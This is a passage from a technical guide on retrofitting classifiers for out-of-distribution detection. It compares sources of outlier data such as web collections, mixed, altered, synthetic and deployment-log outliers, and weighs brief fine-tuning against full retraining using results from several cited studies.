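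Low-rank adapters are a compromise between training the whole model and training only the last layer. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the original 589,824. Adapters in early layers can change the features, which last-layer training can't do. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly if nothing else has changed.

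These advantages are practical and reveal little about how well adapters detect outliers. The OE and energy-margin results above predate the wide use of adapters and don't show whether a low-rank change is enough. A team that prefers adapters, perhaps because its model is very large, should compare a few ranks on validation outliers and, if possible, run full fine-tuning once as a reference.

A developer willing to run two networks can also fine-tune all the weights of a copy and use it only for detection, while the original model continues to classify with its predictions unchanged. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, combining the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier with the detection output of a second network trained jointly to classify and to detect outliers. On CIFAR-10, this pair missed 16.0% of OOD images on average, compared with 16.1% when the jointly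 trained network did both jobs. A pair whose detector had been trained without the classification task missed 21.4%. The detection copy should therefore keep its classification loss during fine-tuning, even though its class predictions won't be used.

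## Choosing or making the outlier examples

The choice of outliers can matter more than the choice of loss. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters and tested whether it could detect handwritten digits as out-of-distribution. Using CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised the AUROC only from 89.6% to 91.4%, while using handwritten characters from EMNIST raised it to 99.8%. The EMNIST result is close to a best case because EMNIST and the test digits come from the same archive of handwriting, and developers rarely know so precisely what their users will send.

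A developer can collect outliers, alter in-distribution (ID) examples, generate synthetic outliers, or use unlabelled inputs from the deployed system.

### Collected images and text

The simplest source is a large public collection with the model's own classes removed. For most of their small-image classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of pictures from the web. Such outliers don't have to resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. With detection set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, fine-tuning a house-number classifier with these pictures cut its false-alarm rate from 11.4% to 0.3% when the OOD inputs were icons such as emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% when they were letters from street photographs.

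Variety matters more than quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from only ten classes of CIFAR-100, its average AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added very little. In their main experiments, the AUPR was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with the web collection. Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier.

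The number of images mattered much less. Fine-tuning was so short that it often used only about 1% of the 80 million images, and limiting the supply to 50,000 made almost no difference. A team that has to check its outliers by hand should therefore look for more kinds of images first.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using ID images with added noise as outliers, but these were a poor substitute for varied examples. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

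80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available. Its creators at MIT withdrew it in 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that it contained offensive labels and images. Later studies use other collections, such as OpenImages, so their results may differ from the original OE figures because of the outliers rather than the method.

For text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia. Detection improved significantly when they first processed these sentences to look more like the ID text. Without this step, the network could learn superficial differences in formatting. The subject matter was less important. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg only raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

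An outlier set should include some easy examples as well as difficult ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the classifier got better at detecting the hardest OOD inputs but slightly worse at detecting noise.

### Mixing outliers with ID images

Collected outliers help least when the new classes closely resemble the known ones. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* tested this with classifiers of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each classifier learned only some of the classes in its dataset. The remaining classes served as near-OOD inputs, and images from the other three datasets as far-OOD inputs. The training outliers were web photographs, after a filter removed 491,000 pictures related to any of the four subjects.

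OE greatly improved far-OOD detection but slightly worsened near-OOD detection on all four datasets. A plot of the classifier's features suggests that this happened because the outliers surrounded the far-OOD images, while many near-OOD images lay next to or inside the known classes, where there were few outliers.

The proposed remedy, MixOE, fills this gap by blending each outlier with an ID image. If the ID image has a share a in the blend, the new image and its training target are

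x̃ = a · x_in + (1 − a) · x_out

ỹ = a · y_in + (1 − a) · U

where y_in gives all the probability to the correct class and U gives every class the same probability. For a classifier of 150 bird species, a blend with a = 0.7 has a target of 0.7 + 0.3/150 = 0.702 for the correct species. The model's confidence should thus fall gradually as the bird fades into the outlier. With a = 0, the method is ordinary OE. A second version pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of blending them.

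The table shows how much OE and the patch version each change the share of OOD images detected, in percentage points relative to MSP, when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

| Classifier | Near-OOD, OE | Near-OOD, MixOE | Far-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +8.0 | +27.6 | +28.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +12.8 | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +7.4 | +4.9 | +5.4 |
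| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +29.3 | +23.2 |

MixOE was the only method in the comparison that improved both kinds of detection on every dataset, and it also raised average accuracy by about one percentage point. But near-OOD detection remained poor. In one of the three divisions of the bird data, the classifier detected only 27.7% of new species, up from 22.6%.

The blends need both ID and outlier images. Mixing ID images only with each other gave smaller near-OOD gains and rarely helped with far-OOD images. Adding this kind of mixing to OE as a separate loss reduced accuracy by up to 10% and made detection worse than MSP. The two losses can set conflicting targets for similar images, because a blend of two ID images has a target of at least 50% for one of its classes, while the OE target is equal probabilities for all classes.

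### Altered ID examples

A team with no outlier collection can make outliers entirely from its ID images. LCVD, the cross-class method of Zhao and colleagues, averages the pixels of ten randomly chosen training images into a blur that no longer belongs to any of their classes. It then picks one of those classes at random and trains the network to reject that class for the blurred image, using the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the class. The loss is 0.92 when p is 0.6 and 0.11 when p is 0.1.

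Blends of five images still looked much like ID images, and the gains levelled off by about twenty. With blends of ten, the average AUROC of MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 78.7% to 82.4% over eight OOD sets. The method makes about 71,000 small images a second, compared with about 1,600 for an older method that uses a generative network.

Zhao and colleagues report that LCVD outperformed OE, whose AUROC in the same test was only 78.1%, slightly below that of the classifier before fine-tuning. But they used ID images distorted with noise as the outliers for OE, and outliers of this kind had already failed in the original OE experiments. The comparison is fair for a team that has only ID images, but it doesn't show how LCVD compares with OE fine-tuned on a varied collection of real outliers.

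#### Simple transformations

OEST, the method of Wu and colleagues, alters one image at a time. It rotates the image, shuffles its patches, cuts out a piece, blurs it, adds noise or keeps only its edges. Fine-tuning then raises the energy of altered images relative to unaltered ones. The newer version of the method uses the loss

−log σ((E(x_altered) − E(x_ID)) / β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies, so the developer has no margins to set.

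Ten epochs of this fine-tuning raised the average AUROC of the energy score on CIFAR-10 from 90.0% to 96.3%. Wu and colleagues also tried each alteration alone. Over the same six OOD sets, rotation averaged 95.7%, shuffled patches 95.6%, cutting out a piece 94.0%, blur 93.9% and edges 93.0%. Noise alone lowered the average to 88.0%. (The paper prints slightly different averages for rotation and shuffled patches, but they don't match its six separate results.)

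Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, replaced LCVD's blends with rotated images and found that detection was worse than with any other input they tried, including pure noise. The difference in losses probably explains much of this disagreement. LCVD trains the network to reject the class "dog" for a rotated dog, which conflicts with what the network has learned about dogs. OEST only trains the network to give the rotated image a higher energy, not to reject its class.

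An alteration's suitability also depends on what users send. People rarely photograph dogs upside down, but a microscope slide has no correct orientation. Fine-tuning a cell classifier to treat rotated slides as outliers would teach it to flag ordinary inputs. Blur causes the same problem if many users have poor cameras.

Even a suitable set of alterations can fail on near-OOD inputs. OEST raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 CIFAR-100 classifier from 80.2% to 88.0%, but lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 79.1% to 75.2%. Wu and colleagues suspect that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks did not have this problem. With ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 82.3% to 94.6%. A team with a small network would therefore benefit from checking near-OOD inputs separately, because a better average can hide a loss on them.

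#### Image backgrounds

Photographs of unknown objects often have the same backgrounds as ID photographs, so *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the backgrounds of the training images as outliers. Before its last layer, a convolutional network holds a grid of feature vectors, each describing one region of the image. The method applies the classifier to each vector separately. If a region of a bird photograph gets a probability below 1% for the correct species, the method treats it as background, such as branches or flowers. Fine-tuning then shrinks the feature vectors of these regions, while the ordinary classification loss preserves the network's ability to tell the classes apart.

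With the energy score, this raised the average AUROC from 88.2% to 93.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet and from 83.6% to 92.1% on CIFAR-100. The method did best on photographs of scenes, which resemble the backgrounds of ID images. It was weaker on close-up textures. On these, it reached 93.9% on the ImageNet version, compared with 97.4% for a method that trains the network to form compact clusters.

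Ye and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet model for 10 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.00005. They also call their CIFAR experiment fine-tuning, but those models trained for 30 epochs from a rate of 0.1, which is a common starting rate for training from scratch. The ImageNet result is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to change a finished model only slightly.

### Synthetic outliers

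A generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN), can produce new outliers. A GAN learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a classifier and a GAN together. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but the false-alarm rate at 95% detection also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same classifier with real outliers then raised the AUROC to 97.2% and cut the false-alarm rate to 11.8%.

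Botschen got better results from synthetic images by making them harder during fine-tuning. The outliers were about 10,000 images from a newer GAN that had learned only from ID data. The method shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the image's energy:

x̂ = x′ − ε · sign(∇E(x′))

Here x′ is the generated image, ∇E(x′) is the gradient of its energy with respect to the pixels, and ε is the size of the shift. The classifier scores the altered outlier as more like its training data, though a person would not see it as more similar. OE trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on such outliers.

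The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets. All rows except the last use the energy score.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9% | 81.8% |
| GAN outliers | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| GAN outliers with random noise | 96.6% | 91.1% |
| GAN outliers with lowered energy | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| No outliers, Mahalanobis distance | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Fine-tuning on unaltered GAN outliers did worse than Mahalanobis distance on the frozen model, so it wasn't worth doing. Lowering the outliers' energy made them useful, particularly on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, random noise did almost as well. Noisy outliers failed elsewhere, but here two of the eight test sets were pure noise, which probably favoured models trained on noisy images. Most of the improvement came in the first three epochs.

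#### Synthesis from training data alone

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) proposes ASCOOD, which makes outliers without a generator or outside images. It calculates how each pixel of an ID image affects the logit of the correct class, then adds a large multiple of this gradient to the image. The pixels that matter most to the classifier, usually those of the object, change the most, while the background remains largely intact. The object becomes unrecognisable to a person, even though the change pushes the classifier towards the original class. Training on these images makes the classifier less confident about them.

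The direction of the change matters. On a classifier of car models, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 91.9% for unknown models, while subtracting it gave 86.3%, slightly below the 87.1% for MSP without outliers. Subtraction produces easier outliers because it lowers the logit of the correct class. MixOE reached 90.2% using outside images.

ASCOOD is especially useful when a classifier relies on backgrounds. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier may mistake an empty lake for a waterbird. On such misleading images, Regmi measured an AUROC of 77.2% for MSP, 92.6% for OE and 97.5% for ASCOOD. The outliers ASCOOD uses keep the background but destroy the bird.

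Most of these results don't come from retrofitting a finished classifier. The car and bird models started from general ImageNet weights and were trained on their task and detection together, while the CIFAR models were trained from scratch. ASCOOD also adds a step that rescales the features before the last layer, so it changes the network as well as its weights. The closest test to a retrofit fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The average AUROC was 94.0%, compared with 92.4% for the best frozen detector and 88.8% for MSP. A finished classifier may suit this method better, because a model at the start of training can't yet identify which pixels matter.

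### Wild data from the deployed system

A deployment log contains the OOD inputs that users send, but using all of it as outliers would penalise the model for recognising familiar inputs. Suppose 90% of the log is ID, the classifier has ten classes and OE has its usual weight of 0.5. For a clear picture of a dog, the loss term that trains the model to label it correctly has weight 1, and the term that trains it to give all classes equal probability has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The total loss would be lowest when the model gives "dog" a probability of (1 + 0.45/10)/(1 + 0.45), or about 72%.

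WOODS avoids this by treating detection as a constrained optimisation problem. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues introduced it in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022). In terms of energy, with zero as the border between ID and OOD, the problem is

- minimise the share of wild inputs with E(x) ≤ 0,
- while at most a share α of labelled ID inputs have E(x) > 0,
- and the classification loss on labelled ID inputs stays at or below a limit τ.

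The first line alone would push the model to reject everything. The second prevents this by limiting false alarms, and the third preserves classification accuracy. Suppose the log has 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and α is 5%. The model can reject about 450 of the 9,000 ID inputs without exceeding the limit. After that, it can reject more of the log only by finding OOD inputs, which nobody has to label.

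Counting inputs above or below zero gives no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces the counts with smooth sigmoid functions. It enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps raising the penalty for exceeding a limit until the model meets it. In OE, the developer instead fixes the balance between classification and detection in advance. A sensible starting value for τ is slightly above the original model's loss.

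#### When the proportion is wrong

WOODS doesn't require the developer to estimate what share of the log is OOD. A simpler method, which ranks the log by energy and treats the top share as outliers, does. If the developer assumes 10% but only 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, at least 900 of the 1,000 chosen "outliers" are ID. If the developer assumes 1% and the true share is 10%, the method uses at most 100 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and probably leaves out the least obvious ones.

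The true share of OOD inputs still affects how well WOODS can learn. At 1%, a batch of 128 wild inputs contains about 1.3 OOD inputs on average. Finding all of them would raise the share of the log that the model rejects by one percentage point, which random variation between batches can easily hide. Results on artificial mixtures with 10% OOD inputs may therefore be too optimistic for a system that receives a smaller share. The developer can collect logs for longer, or take more examples from inputs that a frozen detector flags as likely OOD. But the second option changes the mixture, so its ID inputs will be less typical than the labelled ones.

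#### Familiar classes under changed conditions

The limit on false alarms works only if the labelled ID inputs resemble the ID inputs in the log. If a hospital has replaced its scanner since the labelling, WOODS may learn to reject every image from the new scanner, because the limit is measured on the labelled images and none of them came from that scanner. The new images still show known diseases, so the change of scanner is a covariate shift.

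*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCONE, which extends WOODS to logs that contain ordinary ID inputs, familiar classes under changed conditions, and new classes. SCONE keeps zero as the border for wild inputs but requires labelled ID inputs to have an energy below a negative margin η. If η is −5, an ordinary scan must have an energy below −5. A scan from the new machine has similar features, so even if its energy is 3 units higher, it still falls on the ID side.

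In Bai and colleagues' experiments, SCONE classified corrupted images of known classes much more accurately than WOODS did, though it detected new classes less well on some test sets. If the changes are so large that the network represents the new scans quite differently, the margin can't help, and it is better to label a few hundred of those scans and add them to the ID data.

### Removing ID examples from an outlier set

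Contamination is also a problem in public collections. Wu and colleagues mention that they tend to contain quite a few ID examples, and that removing these takes elaborate algorithms or a lot of human work. A small amount does little harm if it is spread evenly. In the ten-class example, if 5% of the outliers are ID pictures from all classes equally, an ideal classifier still gives a clear dog about 98%. If that 5% consists entirely of dogs, the figure falls to 82%, and dogs become much more likely to trigger false alarms. The developer should therefore look at contamination class by class:

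1. Remove categories by name if the collection has labels. Include subtypes and broader terms, because a picture labelled "poodle" or "pet" may show a dog. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* used WordNet, a dictionary that links related words, to find its 491,000 images.
2. Remove exact and near duplicates of the ID images. Comparing the features of a large pretrained model can also find different photographs of the same kind of object.
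3. For each class, sort the remaining outliers by the probability the original classifier gives that class, and look through the top few hundred. Delete only the real members of the class. A selfie that the classifier calls a pizza with 97% confidence is one of the most useful outliers in the set.
4. Inspect a random sample of what is left. If 300 images contain no ID examples, the true share is probably below 1%.
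5. Remove anything that also appears in the OOD test sets, or the final test will be too easy.

With wild data, the third step is risky if a reviewer deletes only the ID inputs that look typical. The unusual ID inputs would remain in the outlier set, and the model would learn to reject them.

### Choosing among the sources

For ordinary photographs or text, a varied public collection is the best starting point. It has the strongest evidence from fine-tuning, and as few as 50,000 examples can be enough. If the model has to distinguish closely related classes, MixOE with the same collection is worth trying. For specialised images, such as X-rays, public photographs may be too easy to tell apart from the ID data, as they were for the handwriting classifier. Images of the same type that show something else, such as X-rays of other body parts, are better. If none are available, OEST is a reasonable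 second choice, as long as its alterations don't occur in normal use.

Wild data is a good option once the system has collected enough OOD inputs and the team is allowed to use its logs for training. It is the only one of the four sources that reflects what users send. But logs contain only past inputs, so a team could add a public collection to prepare the model for others. Synthetic outliers are worth testing when the simpler sources have failed, particularly if the classifier relies on backgrounds.

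A team can realistically try two or three sources and compare them on the same validation outliers, which should come from a source that none of the candidates trained on. If the validation set consisted of rotated and blurred ID images, OEST would almost certainly score best, even if it missed most of the selfies.

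## Fine-tuning and retraining compared

A team that has outlier examples can use them to fine-tune its existing model briefly, or include them when it trains a replacement from scratch. In the standard image setting, retraining takes about ten times as much computation. Retraining produced the better detector in one of three direct comparisons, and fine-tuning did in the other two.

### What each route costs

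With the usual batches of 128 ID images and 256 outliers, one epoch on CIFAR-10 uses all 50,000 training images and 100,000 outliers.

| Training | Epochs | ID images | Outliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 100 | 5 million | None | 5 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 0.5 million | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Retraining with outliers | 100 | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million |

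These totals are based on the assumptions that every image takes the same amount of compute to process, that training updates all the weights, and that retraining takes as many epochs as the original training did. Even a team that has no classifier yet would process fewer images by training one normally and then fine-tuning it (6.5 million) than by including outliers from the start.

The ratio of ten comes from the number of epochs, so it differs between tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their text classifiers for 5 epochs and fine-tuned them for 2, so retraining would have taken 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning. They trained their word-level language models for 300 epochs and fine-tuned them for 5, which makes the ratio 60.

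The number of epochs is also a poor guide to the number of updates. Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained Dream-OOD, a method whose outliers come from an image generator, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, they started from a finished classifier and trained for 20 epochs. Those 20 epochs took about 128,000 updates, compared with about 31,000 for the 100 epochs, because ImageNet-100 is larger and its batches were an eighth of the size.

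For small images, neither method takes long. At the speed Liu and colleagues reported, retraining would take just under an hour, compared with six minutes for fine-tuning. On ImageNet-1K, with the same two outliers per ID image, fine-tuning for 10 epochs would process about 38 million much larger images, and retraining for 100 epochs would process about 384 million. At that scale, the choice can determine whether a team has enough computing power for the project.

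Image counts leave out several other costs:

- **Memory.** A batch of 384 images needs roughly three times as much memory for intermediate results as a batch of 128. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that retraining sometimes needs more memory than fine-tuning, but with equal batches and all weights trainable, the two should need about the same. Fine-tuning saves memory if the developer freezes the early layers.
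- **Making outliers.** The older generative method that Zhao and colleagues timed would need about ten minutes to make a million small outliers, which is longer than the fine-tuning itself. Ten million fresh ones for retraining would take about 1.7 hours.
- **Tuning runs.** Trying three values for each energy margin takes nine runs. Nine fine-tuning runs process 13.5 million images, still slightly fewer than a single retraining. Nine retrainings would process 135 million.
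- **Validation.** Checking 20,000 images after each epoch adds only about 4% to either route, because validation skips the backward pass, the more expensive part of training.

The main advantage of fine-tuning may be that it makes repeated tuning runs easier, because a detector's settings rarely work at the first attempt. A team that can retrain the model only once has to guess the settings.

### Retraining with real outliers

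The main evidence for retraining is in an appendix to the Outlier Exposure paper. Hendrycks and colleagues compared three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, using varied photographs from the web as outliers. The last column gives the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

| Classifier | Classification error | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.16% | 34.94% |
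| Fine-tuned with OE | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| Retrained with OE | 4.26% | 6.15% |

On the 9,900 ID inputs in the earlier deployment example, these rates would produce about 3,460 false alarms with the original model, 940 after fine-tuning and 610 after retraining. Fine-tuning achieved 88% of the reduction that retraining did, with a tenth of the computation. Retraining could still be worthwhile if a doctor has to look at each alarm, because it would remove about 330 more.

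Retraining also gave the most accurate classifier, with about 100 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images than the fine-tuned one. Hendrycks and colleagues say this pattern is typical, but they give no other figures for it and don't say how many runs the retraining figures cover.

According to the appendix, retraining also gives better calibration than fine-tuning, meaning that the model's probabilities more closely match how often it is right. The appendix lists calibration errors of 9.50% for fine-tuning and 6.15% for retraining, but these are identical to the two false-alarm rates. This looks like a misprint, so no usable figures support the claim. A separate table lists a calibration error of 9.3% for the fine-tuned model but doesn't include a retrained one.

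A model with better accuracy on clean test images may still be less accurate under other conditions. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with OE. The OE model's accuracy was more than 10% lower on familiar classes under changed conditions. They did not include a fine-tuned model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a short fine-tuning run would reduce accuracy less.

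Changing the score can sometimes improve a fine-tuned model as much as retraining it would. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced MSP with the outlier part of the OE loss, which is low when the model spreads its probability evenly over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate only fell from 9.50% to 9.04%, but it fell from 13.99% to 7.45% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.21% to 19.58% on Places365. Because changing the score requires no further training, it makes sense to try it before retraining.

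### Fine-tuning with outliers made from ID images

The two comparisons that favour fine-tuning both used outliers made from the training images. Zhao and colleagues used blends of ten images (LCVD), and Wu and colleagues used rotated, shuffled and otherwise altered images (OEST). The table gives the AUROC averaged over each study's OOD test sets. Mini-ImageNet here is a ten-class set of larger photographs.

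| Method and ID data | Original model | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCVD, CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| LCVD, SVHN | 92.7% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| LCVD, Mini-ImageNet | 75.1% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| OEST, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 96.3% | 92.1% |

Retraining improved detection in every row, but by less than fine-tuning did. For LCVD, the gain from retraining was about four-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and roughly half on SVHN and Mini-ImageNet. For OEST, it was a third.

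Zhao and colleagues retrained for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold after 100 and 150 epochs. They fine-tuned at 0.001, the rate at which the original training had ended, until the network converged. They call the differences narrow, and the 0.7-point gap on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation overall, because fine-tuning did better on all three datasets.

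They suggest that a network needs to learn the classes before it can usefully reject blends of them. A blend of dogs, ships and birds still contains traces of each. If a network trained from scratch has to reject such images while still learning to recognize dogs, it may also become less confident about real dogs, which narrows the gap between ID and OOD scores.

Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A network that sees altered images from the start of training may learn to recognise the alterations by simple differences in colour and texture. A trained network already represents whole objects, so fine-tuning can teach it what is wrong with the dog itself in a shuffled image. Neither group tested its explanation, for example by examining what the retrained network had learned.

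The OEST comparison also has a labelling problem. Its caption says that the outliers were only rotated images, but the fine-tuned result matches that of the full method, which uses all six alterations. If the retrained model used only rotation, the right comparison is with rotation-only fine-tuning, which averaged 95.7% and would still lead by 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues don't report the learning rate or number of epochs for the retrained model, so poor settings could explain part of the gap.

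### Benchmarks against other trained detectors

Wu and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned models with ten methods that they list as trained from scratch, none of which used a collection of real outliers. On CIFAR-10, OEST averaged an AUROC of 96.3%, ahead of RotPred (95.3%), which trains the network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class. On CIFAR-100, the lead was larger (88.0% against 84.4%).

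With OEST, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose slightly, from 77.25% to 77.63%, while RotPred had 76.03% and another method, CSI, had only 61.60%. But on CIFAR-10 images, the nearest OOD set for a CIFAR-100 classifier, OEST did worse than the best method trained from scratch, with an AUROC of 75.2% compared to 79.1%.

This comparison shows that fine-tuning can compete with specialised training, but it can't show which route is better for a given method, because the methods differ in much more than their starting weights. It also shows that training from scratch doesn't guarantee better detection than a frozen model. On CIFAR-100, eight of the ten methods had a lower average AUROC than the best frozen detector in the table, a variant of Mahalanobis distance that reached 82.0%. On CIFAR-10, five of the ten did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on a frozen model. A team that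 retrains or fine-tunes a model to improve detection should compare the result with frozen detectors.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Of the possible explanations, the source of the outliers fits the results best. Retraining did better than fine-tuning when the outliers were varied web photographs, and worse when they were images made from the training set. Web photographs don't conflict with what the network is learning about its own classes, so including them while the features form may help. OE slightly outperformed energy-margin fine-tuning in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, which is weak evidence for the same explanation, but the losses also differed in those tests.

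This explanation is still conjecture, because the three studies used different losses and none tested both kinds of outlier with everything else unchanged. How the altered images are used may matter too. RotPred uses rotated images successfully from the start of training, but it trains the model to predict the rotation rather than to reject the image.

The number of updates alone can't explain why retraining did better in the OE study while fine-tuning did better with LCVD. In the OE study, the retrained network trained on outliers for 100 epochs and the fine-tuned one for 10, which might account for the retrained network's advantage. But the retrained LCVD network trained on outliers for 200 epochs and still did worse than the fine-tuned one. Total training time doesn't explain the result either, because the fine-tuned OE network had 110 total epochs and did worse than the retrained one,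 which had 100.

Learning rate is harder to rule out. A rate of 0.1 lets training reorganise the features, while 0.001 mostly adjusts existing ones. Reorganising the features could help when the outliers are informative and do harm when they are misleading. Testing this would require starting from the trained weights and using the high rate for a full 100 epochs, and none of the three comparisons includes such a run.

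A stronger starting model seems to help fine-tuning, since OEST made near-OOD detection worse on a small CIFAR-100 classifier but better on larger ones. That can't explain why OE and OEST disagree on CIFAR-10, though, because the original classifiers in both studies were about 95% accurate. The choice of score doesn't explain the disagreement between studies either, since the OE and LCVD comparisons both used MSP.

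More recent work tends to assume fine-tuning rather than test it against retraining. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes fine-tuning a pretrained network as the common setting for methods based on outlier exposure, and adopts it without comparing against a retrained model. A team with a small dataset could run the missing experiment by training four models, one for each combination of outlier type and training method (fine-tuning or retraining), using the same network, loss and test sets. With a dataset of 50,000 small images, the four runs would process about 33 million images in total, which would take about two hours at the speed Liu and colleagues reported.

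### Why a trained model needs few updates

A trained classifier already gets most ID images right, so the classification loss hardly changes it. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the gradient on that class's logit is only −0.01. For the earlier outlier with logits (5, 1, 0), the weighted OE gradient on the top logit is 0.32, 32 times as large in magnitude. The first updates therefore mainly correct the model's behaviour on outliers, using features it has already learned.

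Unlike a trained network, a fresh one usually has logits close to zero, so it gives every class nearly the same probability for any image. OE trains the network to do this for outliers, so the outlier term has almost no effect at first. As the network becomes more confident, the term begins to influence which features the network learns.

The energy-margin loss is less well suited to training from scratch. With ten classes and all logits at zero, the energy is −2.3. An outlier already satisfies the recommended CIFAR-10 margin of −5, but an ID image is far from its margin of −23. Its energy penalty, weighted by 0.1, is about 43, while its classification loss is 2.3. Much of the early training would go into raising every logit, which doesn't help the network tell the classes apart. Margins are also usually chosen from the energies of a trained model, which isn't available when training from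 scratch.

Some methods introduce the outliers partway through training. Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained VOS, which generates artificial feature vectors as outliers, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and introduced the outliers at epoch 40. Benchmarks count this as training from scratch, but for the detection loss it is closer to a long fine-tuning run at a high learning rate.

### What learning curves show

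The training loss often settles quickly. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, the loss converged within two epochs. Botschen saw most of the improvement from adversarial outliers in the first three epochs.

The fine-tuning loss can converge while the detector is still poor, because the loss measures only how well the model handles its training outliers. Before fine-tuning, PixelCNN++ assigned higher probability to most house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, giving an AUROC of 15.8%. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 75.8%, but catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 86.9% of ID images. To decide when to stop, the developer also needs to track detection on validation outliers from another source.

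Short fine-tuning runs are also easier to justify when the training and test outliers are alike. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) trained a vision transformer until its validation performance stopped improving, then fine-tuned it with outlier exposure for five epochs. The outliers came from the training split of the dataset that supplied the OOD test images. Five epochs may be enough to learn one known kind of outlier but too few, or too many, for detecting others.

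### Fine-tuning in 50 updates

*Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the process much further. Its method, SFT, makes outliers by shuffling the patches and colour channels of ID images, and uses a loss equivalent to OE's. On ImageNet-1K, SFT makes only 50 updates, less than one epoch. With ResNetv2-101, a large residual network, the share of OOD images that the energy score missed fell from 71.0% to 45.5%.

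SFT uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the weights that would increase the loss the most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. The idea is that such a model should also work better on OOD inputs that differ from its training outliers. Each update requires two gradient computations instead of one.

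Most of the improvement doesn't depend on SAM. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the energy score missed 50.5% after fine-tuning, so SGD achieved about 80% of the reduction. Fine-tuning on ID images alone had no benefit with either optimiser. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the short run with outliers, and a team can try 50 SGD updates before adding anything more complicated.

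Most of the reported time saving comes from running OE for 100 epochs instead of the usual 10. On a small network for CIFAR-10, SFT took 19.4 seconds for 300 updates, while OE took 847.65 seconds, about 44 times as long. Ten epochs of OE would have taken about 85 seconds, a little over four times as long as SFT. OE also missed fewer OOD images, 22.4% compared with 26.9% for SFT.

However, the OE model had the advantage of real outliers. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave SFT real outliers too, it missed 20.9%, which was 1.5 points fewer than OE. This is better evidence for short runs than the timing, because it suggests that a long run isn't necessary even with good outliers. Such a small gap on one network doesn't establish that SFT is better than OE.

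SFT can also make detection much worse on a common kind of network. On a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, it increased the share of missed OOD images from 57.8% to 78.7%. With group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, the share fell from 56.3% to 43.2%. Fine-tuning can still work with batch normalisation, as it did on the ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues improved. Shuffled images might cause the failure by altering the batch statistics, but the experiment doesn't test this.

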